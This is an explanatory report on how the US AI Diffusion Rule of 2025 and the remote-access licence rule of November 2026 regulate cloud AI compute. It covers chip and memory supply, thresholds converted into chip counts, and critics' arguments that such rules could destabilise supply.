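# Whether export rules and capacity limits on cloud computing could destabilise the supply of AI compute

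## How AI compute is supplied and what it would mean to destabilise it

AI compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train AI models and run them for users. Most of it comes from specialised chips, called GPUs or accelerators, housed by the thousand in data centres. Many users of compute do not own these chips but rent capacity on them from cloud providers, which own or lease the data centres.

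Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, mainly to keep them from the Chinese military. A company that cannot buy a chip may still be able to rent one abroad and use it over a network, which regulators call remote access. Governments have therefore begun to regulate cloud providers as well as chip sellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, brought such a rule into force on 19 November 2026. Capacity limits are another kind of restriction, which cap how much compute a country, company or place may install.

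People disagree about whether export rules and capacity limits on cloud computing could destabilise the supply of AI compute. Some expect these measures to disrupt a market that is already short of chips, some expect the market to absorb them at an acceptable cost, and others think the outcome depends on how the measures are designed and timed. All three views depend on assumptions about how chips reach customers and how much slack the supply chain has.

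### From chip designer to customer

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use. Google and Amazon design their own, with help from firms such as Broadcom and Marvell. None of these companies manufactures the chips. The research group Epoch AI tracks three inputs that they must buy from others: logic wafers, the silicon discs that carry the processor circuits; high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor; and advanced packaging, which joins the two.

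The logic wafers come from TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). In 2026 all the main families of AI chip were moving to TSMC's 3-nanometre manufacturing process, N3, which until then had been used mostly for phone and personal computer chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimated that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

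TSMC cannot respond quickly to such a jump. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in April on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. An entirely new process takes five to seven years to go from development to volume production, he said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In the meantime, TSMC can convert older production lines or shift wafers from one group of customers to another. Chiam and colleagues calculated that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 would be enough for about 700,000 more of Nvidia's newest Rubin chips, if memory and packaging were also available. They also wrote that AI customers were getting clear priority over consumer electronics. Wei denied in April that TSMC favoured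 some customers over others.

Memory is a separate industry with a similar problem. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM from the same kind of wafers as DRAM, the ordinary working memory in servers, phones and laptops. According to Chiam and colleagues, HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as the same amount of ordinary DRAM. Making more HBM therefore reduces the supply of memory for everything else by more than it adds for AI. Packaging was easier to supply by 2026, since TSMC could pass some of the work to outside firms and Intel offered an alternative method.

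Manufacturers such as Dell then build the finished chips into servers, which takes little time. Burch and Margulies (2026), in *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom*, reported in June that a buyer could order servers with Nvidia's B300 chip for a down payment of 10–20% and receive them in 8 to 16 weeks. They concluded that chips were no longer hard to get. This is hard to reconcile with TSMC's account of its order book and with memory prices in the following months. The 8 to 16 weeks is probably the wait for a modest order through a reseller, which can be short while the largest buyers are still rationed.

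A server also needs a building with power and cooling, and the waits here are as long as in chipmaking. Burch and Margulies found that North American utilities were quoting four to seven years for a grid connection, and that almost every colocation site (a building where operators rent space for their own servers) in the United States and Canada was full. Some builders avoid the grid by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. Turbine makers were quoting waits of three to four years, and the investment firm Apollo noted in *The Growing Compute Shortage* (2026) that GE Vernova and Siemens Energy had nearly sold out their production through 2029.

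People in the industry disagree about whether chips or power held supply back more. Wei has said cloud providers told him that they had started work on their power supply five or six years earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck". Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes this as evidence that the real shortage was of chips. Both accounts can be true, because a large company that secured its electricity years ago may still be short of chips, while a newcomer with a few dozen servers on order may have no site with enough power to run them.

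### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and contracts signed in advance

Customers rent data-centre computing power from two kinds of cloud provider. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are the few very large companies, and they fund much of their building from their own cash flow. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are newer and smaller, mainly rent out AI chips, and rely heavily on borrowed money. Established neoclouds were paying about 9% interest in mid-2026 and newcomers were paying 11% or more, according to Burch and Margulies.

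A neocloud must spend most of its money before it earns any. The chips cost more than the building, and customers start paying rent only when the chips are running. Because chips lose value quickly, lenders are reluctant to rely on them alone, so they look at the rental contract. This contract is usually "take-or-pay", meaning the customer owes the agreed price whether or not it uses the capacity. A neocloud with such a contract can raise a chip-backed loan, which is secured on the chips and on the contracts that pay for them. Newcomers often struggle to get this loan because lenders require signed contracts before they will fund the chips, and customers want to see the chips before they sign.

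The AI developers that train the largest models commit early because they want certainty of supply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes deals of four to five years for clusters of 50 or 100 megawatts, or roughly 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A contract of that length lets the neocloud borrow for the same term, which removes most of the risk that rents will fall before it has repaid the loan. But Burch and Margulies write that few of the smaller buyers who deal with new neoclouds will sign for more than twelve months, because they fear being stuck with outdated chips.

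Hyperscalers and neoclouds are also each other's customers. A hyperscaler may rent a whole cluster from a neocloud and sublet it to an AI developer, so that the neocloud's lender can rely on the hyperscaler's credit. Larger neoclouds resell capacity from smaller ones under their own name. AI developers also rent from rivals. In May 2026, for example, Anthropic announced a deal to rent capacity from its competitor xAI. These arrangements spread scarce chips to whoever can pay for them, and they mean that a single cluster may have an owner, a lender, a reseller and an end user in different countries.

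### How tight supply was up to October 2026

Rents for Nvidia's older Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) rose between late 2025 and early 2026, though for much of 2025 the industry had expected them to fall as the Blackwell generation (the B200 and its successors) replaced Hopper. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers and arranges some rentals itself, put a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 per chip per hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, a rise of almost 40%. By then customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September, and some were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier. The March price was high for an ageing chip but below the early 2023 price of about $3.00 shown in an Apollo chart based on SemiAnalysis data.

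Newer chips rose faster. The investor Tunguz, using an index from the data firm Ornn, reported that the B200 had gone from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 some six weeks later. For the last weeks before the US rule, EconoTimes_placeholder

 

*(Correction: the bracketed placeholder just above is a slip of mine and should be deleted. The sentence reads as follows.)*

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two figures for the H100's rental price in the last weeks before the US rule, one from completed rentals and one from advertised prices.

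| Measure | Chip | Price per chip per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts, from a survey | H100 | $1.70 (October 2025); $2.35 (March 2026) | SemiAnalysis |
| Ornn Compute Price Index | B200 | $2.31 (early March 2026); $4.95 (about six weeks later) | Tunguz |
| Completed neocloud rentals | H100 | $2.74 (16 October 2026) | EconoTimes |
| Median of 36 advertised on-demand rates | H100 | $3.53 (12–18 October 2026, provisional) | EconoTimes |

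Two measures of the same chip's price therefore differed by almost 30% in the same week. Providers rarely change their advertised on-demand prices, while buyers and sellers negotiate contracts privately and at different prices. The difference between the March figure of $2.35 and the October figure of $2.74 is not evidence of a price rise, because only changes within one index are informative. The index of completed rentals was fairly stable in mid-October, down 1.8% over a week and up 4.6% over thirty days.

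Contract prices for DRAM memory rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), which took them to about two and a half times their earlier level in six months. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* cites an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that third-quarter DRAM revenue rose 369% on the year while shipments rose only about 4%. Forecasts for the fourth quarter were for slower price growth, with Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026) giving 10–15% for conventional DRAM.

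These prices distort the usual measure of investment, which is money spent. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecast that the major cloud companies' capital spending would grow by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory making up 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. If total spending in 2025 is set at 100, the forecast implies that spending on everything other than memory would be about 105 in 2026 and about 95 in 2027, so memory would account for all of the growth in 2027.

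In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget to $60–64 billion, from $52–56 billion in April. In October it told investors that demand exceeded supply even after it had checked its customers' finances, building sites and electricity, and that supply would be even tighter in 2027 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"*). Asian chip shares were falling sharply at the time, a month before the US rule took effect, on worries about interest rates and about whether AI companies could keep paying for construction.

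### What it means to regulate at the cloud layer

A conventional export control applies when a chip is transferred or crosses a border. The seller checks where the chip is going (a destination control) or who will use it and for what (an end-use control), and applies for a licence if one is required. Once the chip has arrived lawfully, the seller has few remaining obligations.

Regulation at the cloud layer requires providers to find out who their customers are and, depending on the rule, how much capacity each customer uses and where its parent company is headquartered. A provider may then have to obtain a licence, cap the customer's use or turn the customer away. Because renting is a continuing service, these duties can last as long as the contract does. They can also apply to chips that a provider has already bought, installed and borrowed against, which a control on new shipments does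 not cover.

Resale makes the task harder because a neocloud that rents a cluster to a hyperscaler may not know which developer uses it. SemiAnalysis had also heard of renters who divided their clusters and sublet the parts. A rule must specify which company in the chain has to check the end user. Capacity limits avoid this problem because officials can count chips or megawatts without knowing who the customers are, but they restrict permitted and unpermitted users alike.

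### Four signs of destabilisation

Higher costs and annoyed customers do not amount to destabilisation. Four signs would, and each of them is observable.

Stranded capacity means chips or data centres that a company has built or ordered but cannot deliver, use or rent as planned. Signs of it include empty halls, chips in warehouses and cancelled orders. How long the capacity stays unused also matters, because a provider that loses one tenant in a tight market may find another within weeks. Some projects stall without any new rule. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026 operators delayed or abandoned deployments because server makers had raised their prices by more than the cost of components.

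Price swings outside the targeted market would show that a restriction had affected people it was not meant for. If a rule targets Chinese companies that rent chips in Southeast Asia, examples would include a jump in chip rental prices for European start-ups or higher memory prices for phone makers. The shortage alone was already raising memory prices, however. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) described smartphone production shrinking as memory costs rose. A price swing is therefore evidence against a rule only if it exceeds the movement in the same price index before the rule.

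The financial sign of destabilisation is that providers miss payments or go bankrupt, or that banks refuse to lend to them or charge much higher rates. Burch and Margulies expected many small neoclouds to fail or sell themselves anyway, because larger rivals can borrow at lower rates. A few bankruptcies after a rule would therefore prove little about its effect unless the failed companies had depended on customers it excluded.

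The slowest sign is a lasting fall in investment, or a split of the market into separate supply systems, each with its own chips, foundries and clouds. Factories that TSMC begins in 2026 will reach full output around the end of the decade, so a loss of confidence would affect budgets and orders years before it affected the number of chips. Memory prices affect spending totals, so chips or megawatts are a better measure of investment than dollars. A split could raise total investment, because the two systems would duplicate each other's factories, but each would be less able to cover the other's shortfalls.

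Any of the first three signs can appear locally. A disruption becomes system-wide when it spreads through a shared lender, supplier or price to companies that the rule never covered, and lasts longer than the market needs to find new tenants for the chips. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia loses its main Chinese tenant and stands half empty for three months until another company moves in. Its owner loses money, but customers elsewhere notice nothing. The disruption would be system-wide if the owner defaulted and its lender stopped financing providers in Texas as well, or if so many buyers rushed to secure chips ahead of the next restriction that rents rose on every continent and stayed high.

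## What the rules require: the country caps of 2025 and the remote-access licence of 2026

The United States has written two rules that go beyond chip sales to China and affect compute in other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, would have capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could receive, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The remote-access rule of November 2026 requires licences for data centres that rent large amounts of compute to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo, but it has no caps.

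### Why the controls of October 2022 did not cover rented compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to goods, software and technology. A company may need a licence to send one of these items out of the United States (an export), to send it from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or to change its user or use within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). The October 2022 controls followed this pattern. They covered advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sets out, and companies needed a licence to ship them to China.

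When a customer rents chips abroad, only data and results cross the border. In January 2009, BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that interpretation, a Chinese company barred from importing Nvidia H100s could rent thousands of them in another country.

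BIS narrowed the gap in October 2023. From 17 November 2023, suppliers needed a licence to provide advanced chips to any company headquartered in a Country Group D:5 country or Macau, even if the chips would be installed elsewhere. A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, could no longer buy the chips without a licence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports that some companies doubted whether this requirement had survived the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and that BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it had.

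The 2023 requirement applied only when the Chinese company itself acquired the chips. If a Malaysian or Japanese company bought them for a data centre in Malaysia and rented them to that Chinese company, nobody needed a licence.

### The AI Diffusion Rule: a worldwide licence with three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence for every destination in the world, with exceptions. It covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, as well as some smaller chips with high performance for their area. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, already exceeded 4,800.

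What a buyer had to do depended on its location and its headquarters. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* sorts countries into three tiers, a vocabulary that became common:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany and France | No licence for companies based in these countries, if they signed a certification |
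| 2 | All others, including India, Poland, Switzerland, Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil | Licences up to a cap for each country, with separate routes for small orders and approved companies |
| 3 | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

The certification for Tier 1 companies already required a buyer to promise that it would not, without permission, let a customer from outside Tier 1 rent enough compute to train one of the most advanced AI models.

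BIS gave every Tier 2 country the same cap of 790 million TPP for the three years from 2025 to 2027, so India and Malta had equal allowances. BIS would presume approval for applications below the cap and deny those above it. It would count only the chips it had licensed since the start of 2025, minus any that had broken or left the country. A government could double its country's cap by giving the United States assurances about security.

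Applicants had to attach a purchase order for the quantity they wanted, and licences would generally last one year. These conditions would have made it harder for a company to reserve part of a country's allowance and decide later whether to use it.

### Small orders and approved cloud companies

Under the small-order exception, a company could receive chips without a licence, up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year from all its suppliers combined. It had to buy directly from an exporter, not through a distributor, and certify that it was still below the limit. Companies from Tier 3 could not use the exception, wherever they operated. Small orders would not have counted towards the national cap, which covered only licensed chips.

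Large cloud companies had a different way around the cap. They could apply to become a "validated end user", which BIS approves in advance so that suppliers need no licence for each shipment. A company with its headquarters in Tier 1 could obtain a universal approval and build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, subject to limits on where it placed its compute:

- No more than 25% of its total AI computing power could be outside Tier 1.
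- No more than 7% could be in any one country outside Tier 1.
- A US company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States.

BIS measured these shares in TPP across the whole corporate group. Suppose a US cloud company owned the equivalent of one million H100s. It could place up to 70,000 in Malaysia and 250,000 in all Tier 2 countries together, and it would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. The 70,000 in Malaysia would exceed the country's entire cap, which was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. But to add another 7,000 there, the company would first have to own another 100,000 worldwide. The limits therefore favoured companies that were already very large and tied expansion abroad to the pace of construction at home, where grid connections take years.

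Companies from Tier 2 could apply for a national approval, which covered one country at a time. An approved company's ceiling in each country rose every quarter, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to about 4.3 billion at the end of 2026 and 5.1 billion in 2027. BIS wrote that it chose these numbers to keep clusters built under these ceilings about twelve months behind those needed to train the most advanced models. This allowance did not count towards the country cap either.

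In practice, the 790 million TPP cap would have limited companies that lacked approval and bought more than the small-order exception allowed, probably including many neoclouds outside Tier 1. Approval required regular reports on every chip, staff vetting, round-the-clock security and, for national approvals, lists of customers.

### Limits on training models for foreign customers

The AI Diffusion Rule also controlled exports of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. The controls covered models with unpublished weights and more than 10²⁶ training operations, and BIS would by default refuse licences to export such weights to companies from outside Tier 1.

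Two provisions extended this to cloud providers. An approved cloud company needed permission to train such a model for a customer from outside Tier 1. It could still rent that customer compute to run models, and it could do a limited amount of further training on an existing model.

The second provision covered providers in the United States that rented to the local subsidiary of a foreign company. BIS added this to its "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must look into, because a model trained by the subsidiary would probably end up with the parent abroad. The provider had to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needed one. BIS did not presume that the training itself was unlawful, but a provider that ignored the warning risked liability for helping its customer break the law.

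### The remote-access rule: a licence that depends on the tenant

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed most of this structure, including the worldwide licence and the caps, and introduced an end-use control in their place. A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that gives restricted customers access to a significant volume of computing power. A restricted customer is a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Country Group D:5 or Macau, which in practice mostly means Chinese companies.

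The control applies to data centres in any foreign country, whether Norway or Malaysia, but probably not to those in the United States. BIS describes the data centres as "wherever located", but its summary refers to overseas ones, and a chip that a US company buys and installs domestically is neither exported nor transferred within a foreign country.

The control covers both direct and indirect access, so a provider cannot avoid it by renting to a reseller that it knows has Chinese customers. "Knowledge" in US export law also includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a data centre operator that avoids asking who uses its chips is taking a legal risk. BIS expects data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers.

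The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews these applications case by case, which is more lenient than its treatment of physical supply. When it relaxed its policy on some chip sales to China in January 2026, BIS kept a presumption of denial for chips supplied to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. It would therefore probably refuse to let a Chinese developer own chips in Thailand, but it might let a Thai provider rent the same chips to that developer. How often BIS will approve such rentals is unknown.

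### The threshold and linked data centres

"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, counting only the compute that restricted customers can use. Below that level, a data centre of any size can serve these customers without this licence.

It is less clear how to count several small customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes compute provided to "companies" from the listed countries, which suggests a single total. Wiley describes compute provided to "an entity", and BIS uses both forms in its introduction to the rule. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in the same building, they use 1.58 million TPP each and 15.8 million together. Each start-up is far below the threshold but the total is above it, so the operator needs a licence only if the customers are counted together, which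 is the safer assumption.

Operators must also add up compute across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, including over digital links. Otherwise, a provider could split a Chinese customer's work among several sites and keep each below 12 million TPP. But large clouds normally connect their sites in this way for reliability, so a hyperscaler may have to count restricted customers' compute across a whole region or more. The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest. That would make counting easier, but the separated chips would be harder to reassign to other customers when demand shifts.

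### Changes of use and US content

A licence check at the time of sale would miss a provider that buys chips for European customers and takes on a Chinese one a year later. BIS dealt with this through the concept of an in-country transfer, which includes a change in an item's use. If a data centre starts to provide restricted customers with more than 12 million TPP after the chips have arrived, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase.

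The same concept lets BIS regulate rental while leaving much of its 2009 opinion in place. Legally, the licence covers the chips and their use, not the service. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. The legal distinction makes little difference to an operator, which still has to seek permission before signing the customer.

BIS also removed an exemption for foreign-made products with little US content. Such products are normally exempt from US export law if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value, usually 25% or less. A server assembled in Taiwan from mostly Asian components might qualify. Under the remote-access rule, a company that knows of a prohibited use cannot rely on this exemption at any point in the supply chain, so putting a covered American chip into a foreign server does not change the chip's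 status.

Making a chip in Taiwan does not exempt it from US export rules. US law applies to many foreign-made chips because their design or production depends on American technology, and BIS kept the worldwide version of that provision when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. The rules therefore cover the chips TSMC makes for Nvidia and most competing accelerators from the same factories.

The end-use control also covers a class of chips less powerful than those subject to the 2025 caps. It applies to everything in the main control-list entry for AI chips except separate high-bandwidth memory. A provider therefore cannot avoid the rule by filling a data centre with slower chips from that entry, although it can use more of them before reaching the threshold.

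### The licence for five countries

The second main part of the rule, a destination control, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores licence requirements from 2023 for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which include much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

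The licence requirement for the five countries applies regardless of who will use the compute. Even a Malaysian neocloud with only Malaysian customers needs a licence for its chips. BIS's summary lists no country cap, and no threshold like the 12 million TPP in the end-use control.

Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without one, while a local competitor must apply. The exclusion does not extend to the end-use control, which applies to Microsoft as it does to any other company if its data centre provides a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP.

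BIS also warned governments that tolerate evasion. The possible consequences it listed included import restrictions, a lower status in the US export-control system, and sanctions on the foreign companies involved.

A third part of the rule concerns chipmaking more than clouds. Since 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted AI chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS reduced the ways to overcome that presumption when a chip's designer is from a country where AI chips require a licence. The aim is to stop these designers from having powerful chips made in third countries.

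### Recommender systems, existing services and shipments under way

The end-use control does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. Online retailers and social media companies run this software on large numbers of AI chips, and BIS judged that it does not pose the same threat to national security as training or running advanced models. The exemption could keep a good deal of Chinese business abroad outside the control.

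The exemption could also be hard to check. The same chips can switch from ranking videos to training a language model, and a cloud provider often cannot see what its customers run. An operator that relies on the exemption needs to know what the customer is running as well as who the customer is, which probably means contract terms, monitoring or both.

A data centre that was already providing restricted customers with more than the threshold before the rule was published must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule takes effect. Applying by then is not enough, so whether an operator meets the deadline depends partly on how fast BIS processes applications. An operator that continues without a licence may "face future export restrictions", which means BIS could cut off its supply of new chips. That would matter most to providers that are still growing.

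Morrison Foerster adds that BIS makes significant and contestable claims about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators may therefore be unsure whether their past conduct was legal, as well as whether their future contracts will be.

A separate clause gives qualifying shipments already in transit 30 days to arrive under the old terms. The rest of the rule took effect on publication, three days after BIS put the text on public display. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime. By contrast, BIS had given companies about four months to prepare for the AI Diffusion Rule, from January to May 2025, and shipments in transit in mid-May would have had another month.

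### What the limits amount to in chips

Converting TPP into a number of chips requires the TPP of each chip, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The result is the same at sixteen bits, because the chip is half as fast and each operation counts double. Perkins Coie equates the 790 million TPP cap with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, which also implies about 15,800 TPP per chip.

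The threshold in the remote-access rule is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800, or about 760 H100s. At the mid-October price of $2.74 per chip per hour for completed rentals, 760 H100s would cost about $18 million a year, which is a substantial contract for a start-up but a small one for a leading AI developer.

Newer chips reach the threshold much sooner. Nvidia rates its GB300 at about 15,000 trillion four-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 60,000. A standard rack holds 72 of these chips, or 4.32 million TPP. A data centre can therefore rent 200 GB300s, less than three full racks, to restricted customers before it needs a licence.

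| Limit | TPP | H100 chips | GB300 chips | GB300 racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access threshold (2026) | 12 million | 760 | 200 | 2.8 |
| Small-order exception, per company per year (2025) | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 | 6.2 |
| Country cap for 2025–2027 (2025) | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,200 | 183 |
| Country cap with government assurances (2025) | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 26,300 | 366 |
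| Nationally approved company, per country, end of 2026 (2025) | 4.27 billion | 270,000 | 71,200 | 989 |

The GB300 figures are based on four-bit operations because companies must use the bit length that gives a chip's highest TPP. At eight bits, the GB300's TPP would be about 40,000, and 300 chips would fit under the threshold. Developers often train models at eight or sixteen bits, so the official number overstates the GB300's advantage over the H100 for that work.

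Fixed limits in TPP also become tighter as the industry grows. In 2026, leading AI developers were renting 50-megawatt clusters. One such cluster, with about 24,000 GB300s, has 1.44 billion TPP, almost twice what a Tier 2 country could have licensed in three years under the 2025 cap. The remote-access threshold allows 200 of these chips, which are less than 1% of the cluster and use about 0.4 megawatts. Nvidia's Rubin chips are faster, so the threshold will allow even fewer of them unless BIS raises it.

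Suppose a Japanese neocloud wants to install 5,000 GB300s in Malaysia. Its supplier needs a licence because of the destination, whoever rents the chips. If the neocloud plans to rent 150 of them to a Chinese developer, the developer's share is 9 million TPP and the end-use control does not apply. If the developer later asks for 250 in total, its share rises to 15 million TPP, and the neocloud needs a new licence before it can agree, unless the chips will run a recommender system. A US company with the same plan would not need the first licence if its supplier reported the shipment, but it would need the second.

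### The two rules compared

The remote-access rule has two columns below because its end-use and destination controls have different triggers and exemptions.

| | AI Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | Remote-access rule: end-use control (2026) | Remote-access rule: five-country licence (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers it** | Sending advanced chips to any country | Knowledge that a data centre will give restricted customers more than 12 million TPP, including after a change of use | Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil |
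| **Who bears the duty** | Exporters and resellers; approved cloud companies for placement, security and reporting | Exporters and resellers; data centre owners and operators when the use changes or an existing service continues | Exporters and resellers |
| **Whether quantity is fixed** | Yes, by country, by approved company and by share of a company's total compute | No; BIS can license any amount above the threshold | No |
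| **Who is exempt** | Tier 1 companies that certify; small orders up to 26.9 million TPP a year; approved companies within their limits | Services below the threshold; commercial recommender systems | Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent, if the exporter meets the reporting requirements |

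## The case that cloud-level restrictions destabilise supply

Critics of the two US rules argue that restricting cloud computing inevitably disturbs supply for customers the government does not want to restrict. The industry depends on buildings, contracts and loans that take years to arrange and cannot be changed quickly.

Most published objections date from January 2025 and concern the AI Diffusion Rule. They are forecasts about a rule that never took effect, so nobody could observe whether its caps would have caused shortages. The remote-access rule of November 2026 is in force, but it has no caps, and only some of the older objections apply to it.

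### Who makes the case and what they stand to lose

Two of the critics are think tanks, which sell neither chips nor computing power. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) says the 2025 rule amounts to "a centrally planned global computing economy". In *Export Controls on AI Chips*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation says country caps are as bad an idea as price controls on groceries.

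Other critics had money at stake. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the cloud company Oracle, predicted that the rule would turn the US cloud industry "upside down". Glueck (2025), in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, also claimed that it would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80%. Oracle was unusually exposed because it was far over the limits on how much compute an approved company could place abroad, according to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*. Nvidia, which would have lost chip sales, called the rule a "sweeping overreach", according to TechTarget's *Biden's AI diffusion rule met with heavy backlash*.

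Glueck and ITIF were writing about a draft, and some of their complaints do not apply to the published rule. Both expected companies to have 60 days to prepare, but BIS gave them 120. Both also described the small-order exception as a quota for a whole country, but in the published rule each company had its own allowance.

It is harder to tell how commercial interests might affect the views of SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel and colleagues work. The firm sells data to the industry and arranges some chip rentals. According to 龙, in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*, CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI are among the donors of more than $50 million of hardware for the firm's benchmark. These donors include likely winners and losers from the 2025 rule, so the donations do not point to an obvious bias.

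SemiAnalysis has also changed its emphasis. In its January 2025 article, it accused Microsoft, Amazon and Google of regulatory capture, meaning that they had bent the rule to their own advantage. In November 2026, a week before the remote-access rule took effect, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) warned in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that politicians had not thought through the consequences of cutting off remote access. They argued that renting chips to Chinese developers abroad brings profits to American companies and lets the United States watch the developers' work and cut them off at will. But they added that, if restrictions were imposed, "Biden style diffusion rules make the most sense".

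Garekar (2026) warned in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the November 2026 rule could "snuff out" Southeast Asia's data centre boom.

### How a rule for some providers could reduce supply for others

Put together, the critics' points form an argument in five steps:

1. A data centre is a fixed investment. Its owner picks a site for its power and network connections and commits money years before customers pay.
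2. A new rule deprives the owner of customers or chips at short notice.
3. The owner cannot move the building or easily leave the power contract, so costs continue while income falls.
4. Chip sellers and lenders do not know which projects the next rule will affect, so they become more cautious about other projects as well.
5. Providers with no restricted customers then get fewer chips and more expensive loans, and they build less.

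The early steps of the argument have good support. Glueck pointed out that cloud companies had already invested, made promises to customers, and chosen sites for their power and bandwidth. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues counted about 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction in Malaysia alone, as much as Meta was using worldwide a year earlier. They also described a planned 4.75-gigawatt campus in Brazil, beside a substation with spare wind and hydroelectric power. Such a project is valuable largely because of its location, which the owner cannot take elsewhere.

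An interruption can leave a neocloud paying millions of dollars a month in interest on idle chips. Patel and colleagues put the cost of a cluster of 13,000 GB300 chips at around $1 billion. If a neocloud borrowed 80% of that at 10% interest, a rate between those that established and new neoclouds were paying in mid-2026, it would owe roughly $80 million a year in interest. That is nearly $7 million for every month without a tenant, before the costs of power and the building.

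Providers had some warning of the 2026 rule, although BIS gave only three days' notice of the text, with a longer deadline for existing services. The law firm Baker McKenzie reported that the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to let BIS control remote use of chips, on 12 January 2026. A provider that signed a large Chinese tenant after that date took a foreseeable risk. The licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries was a different kind of measure. Morrison Foerster notes that the industry had generally anticipated some of the rule's changes but not others.

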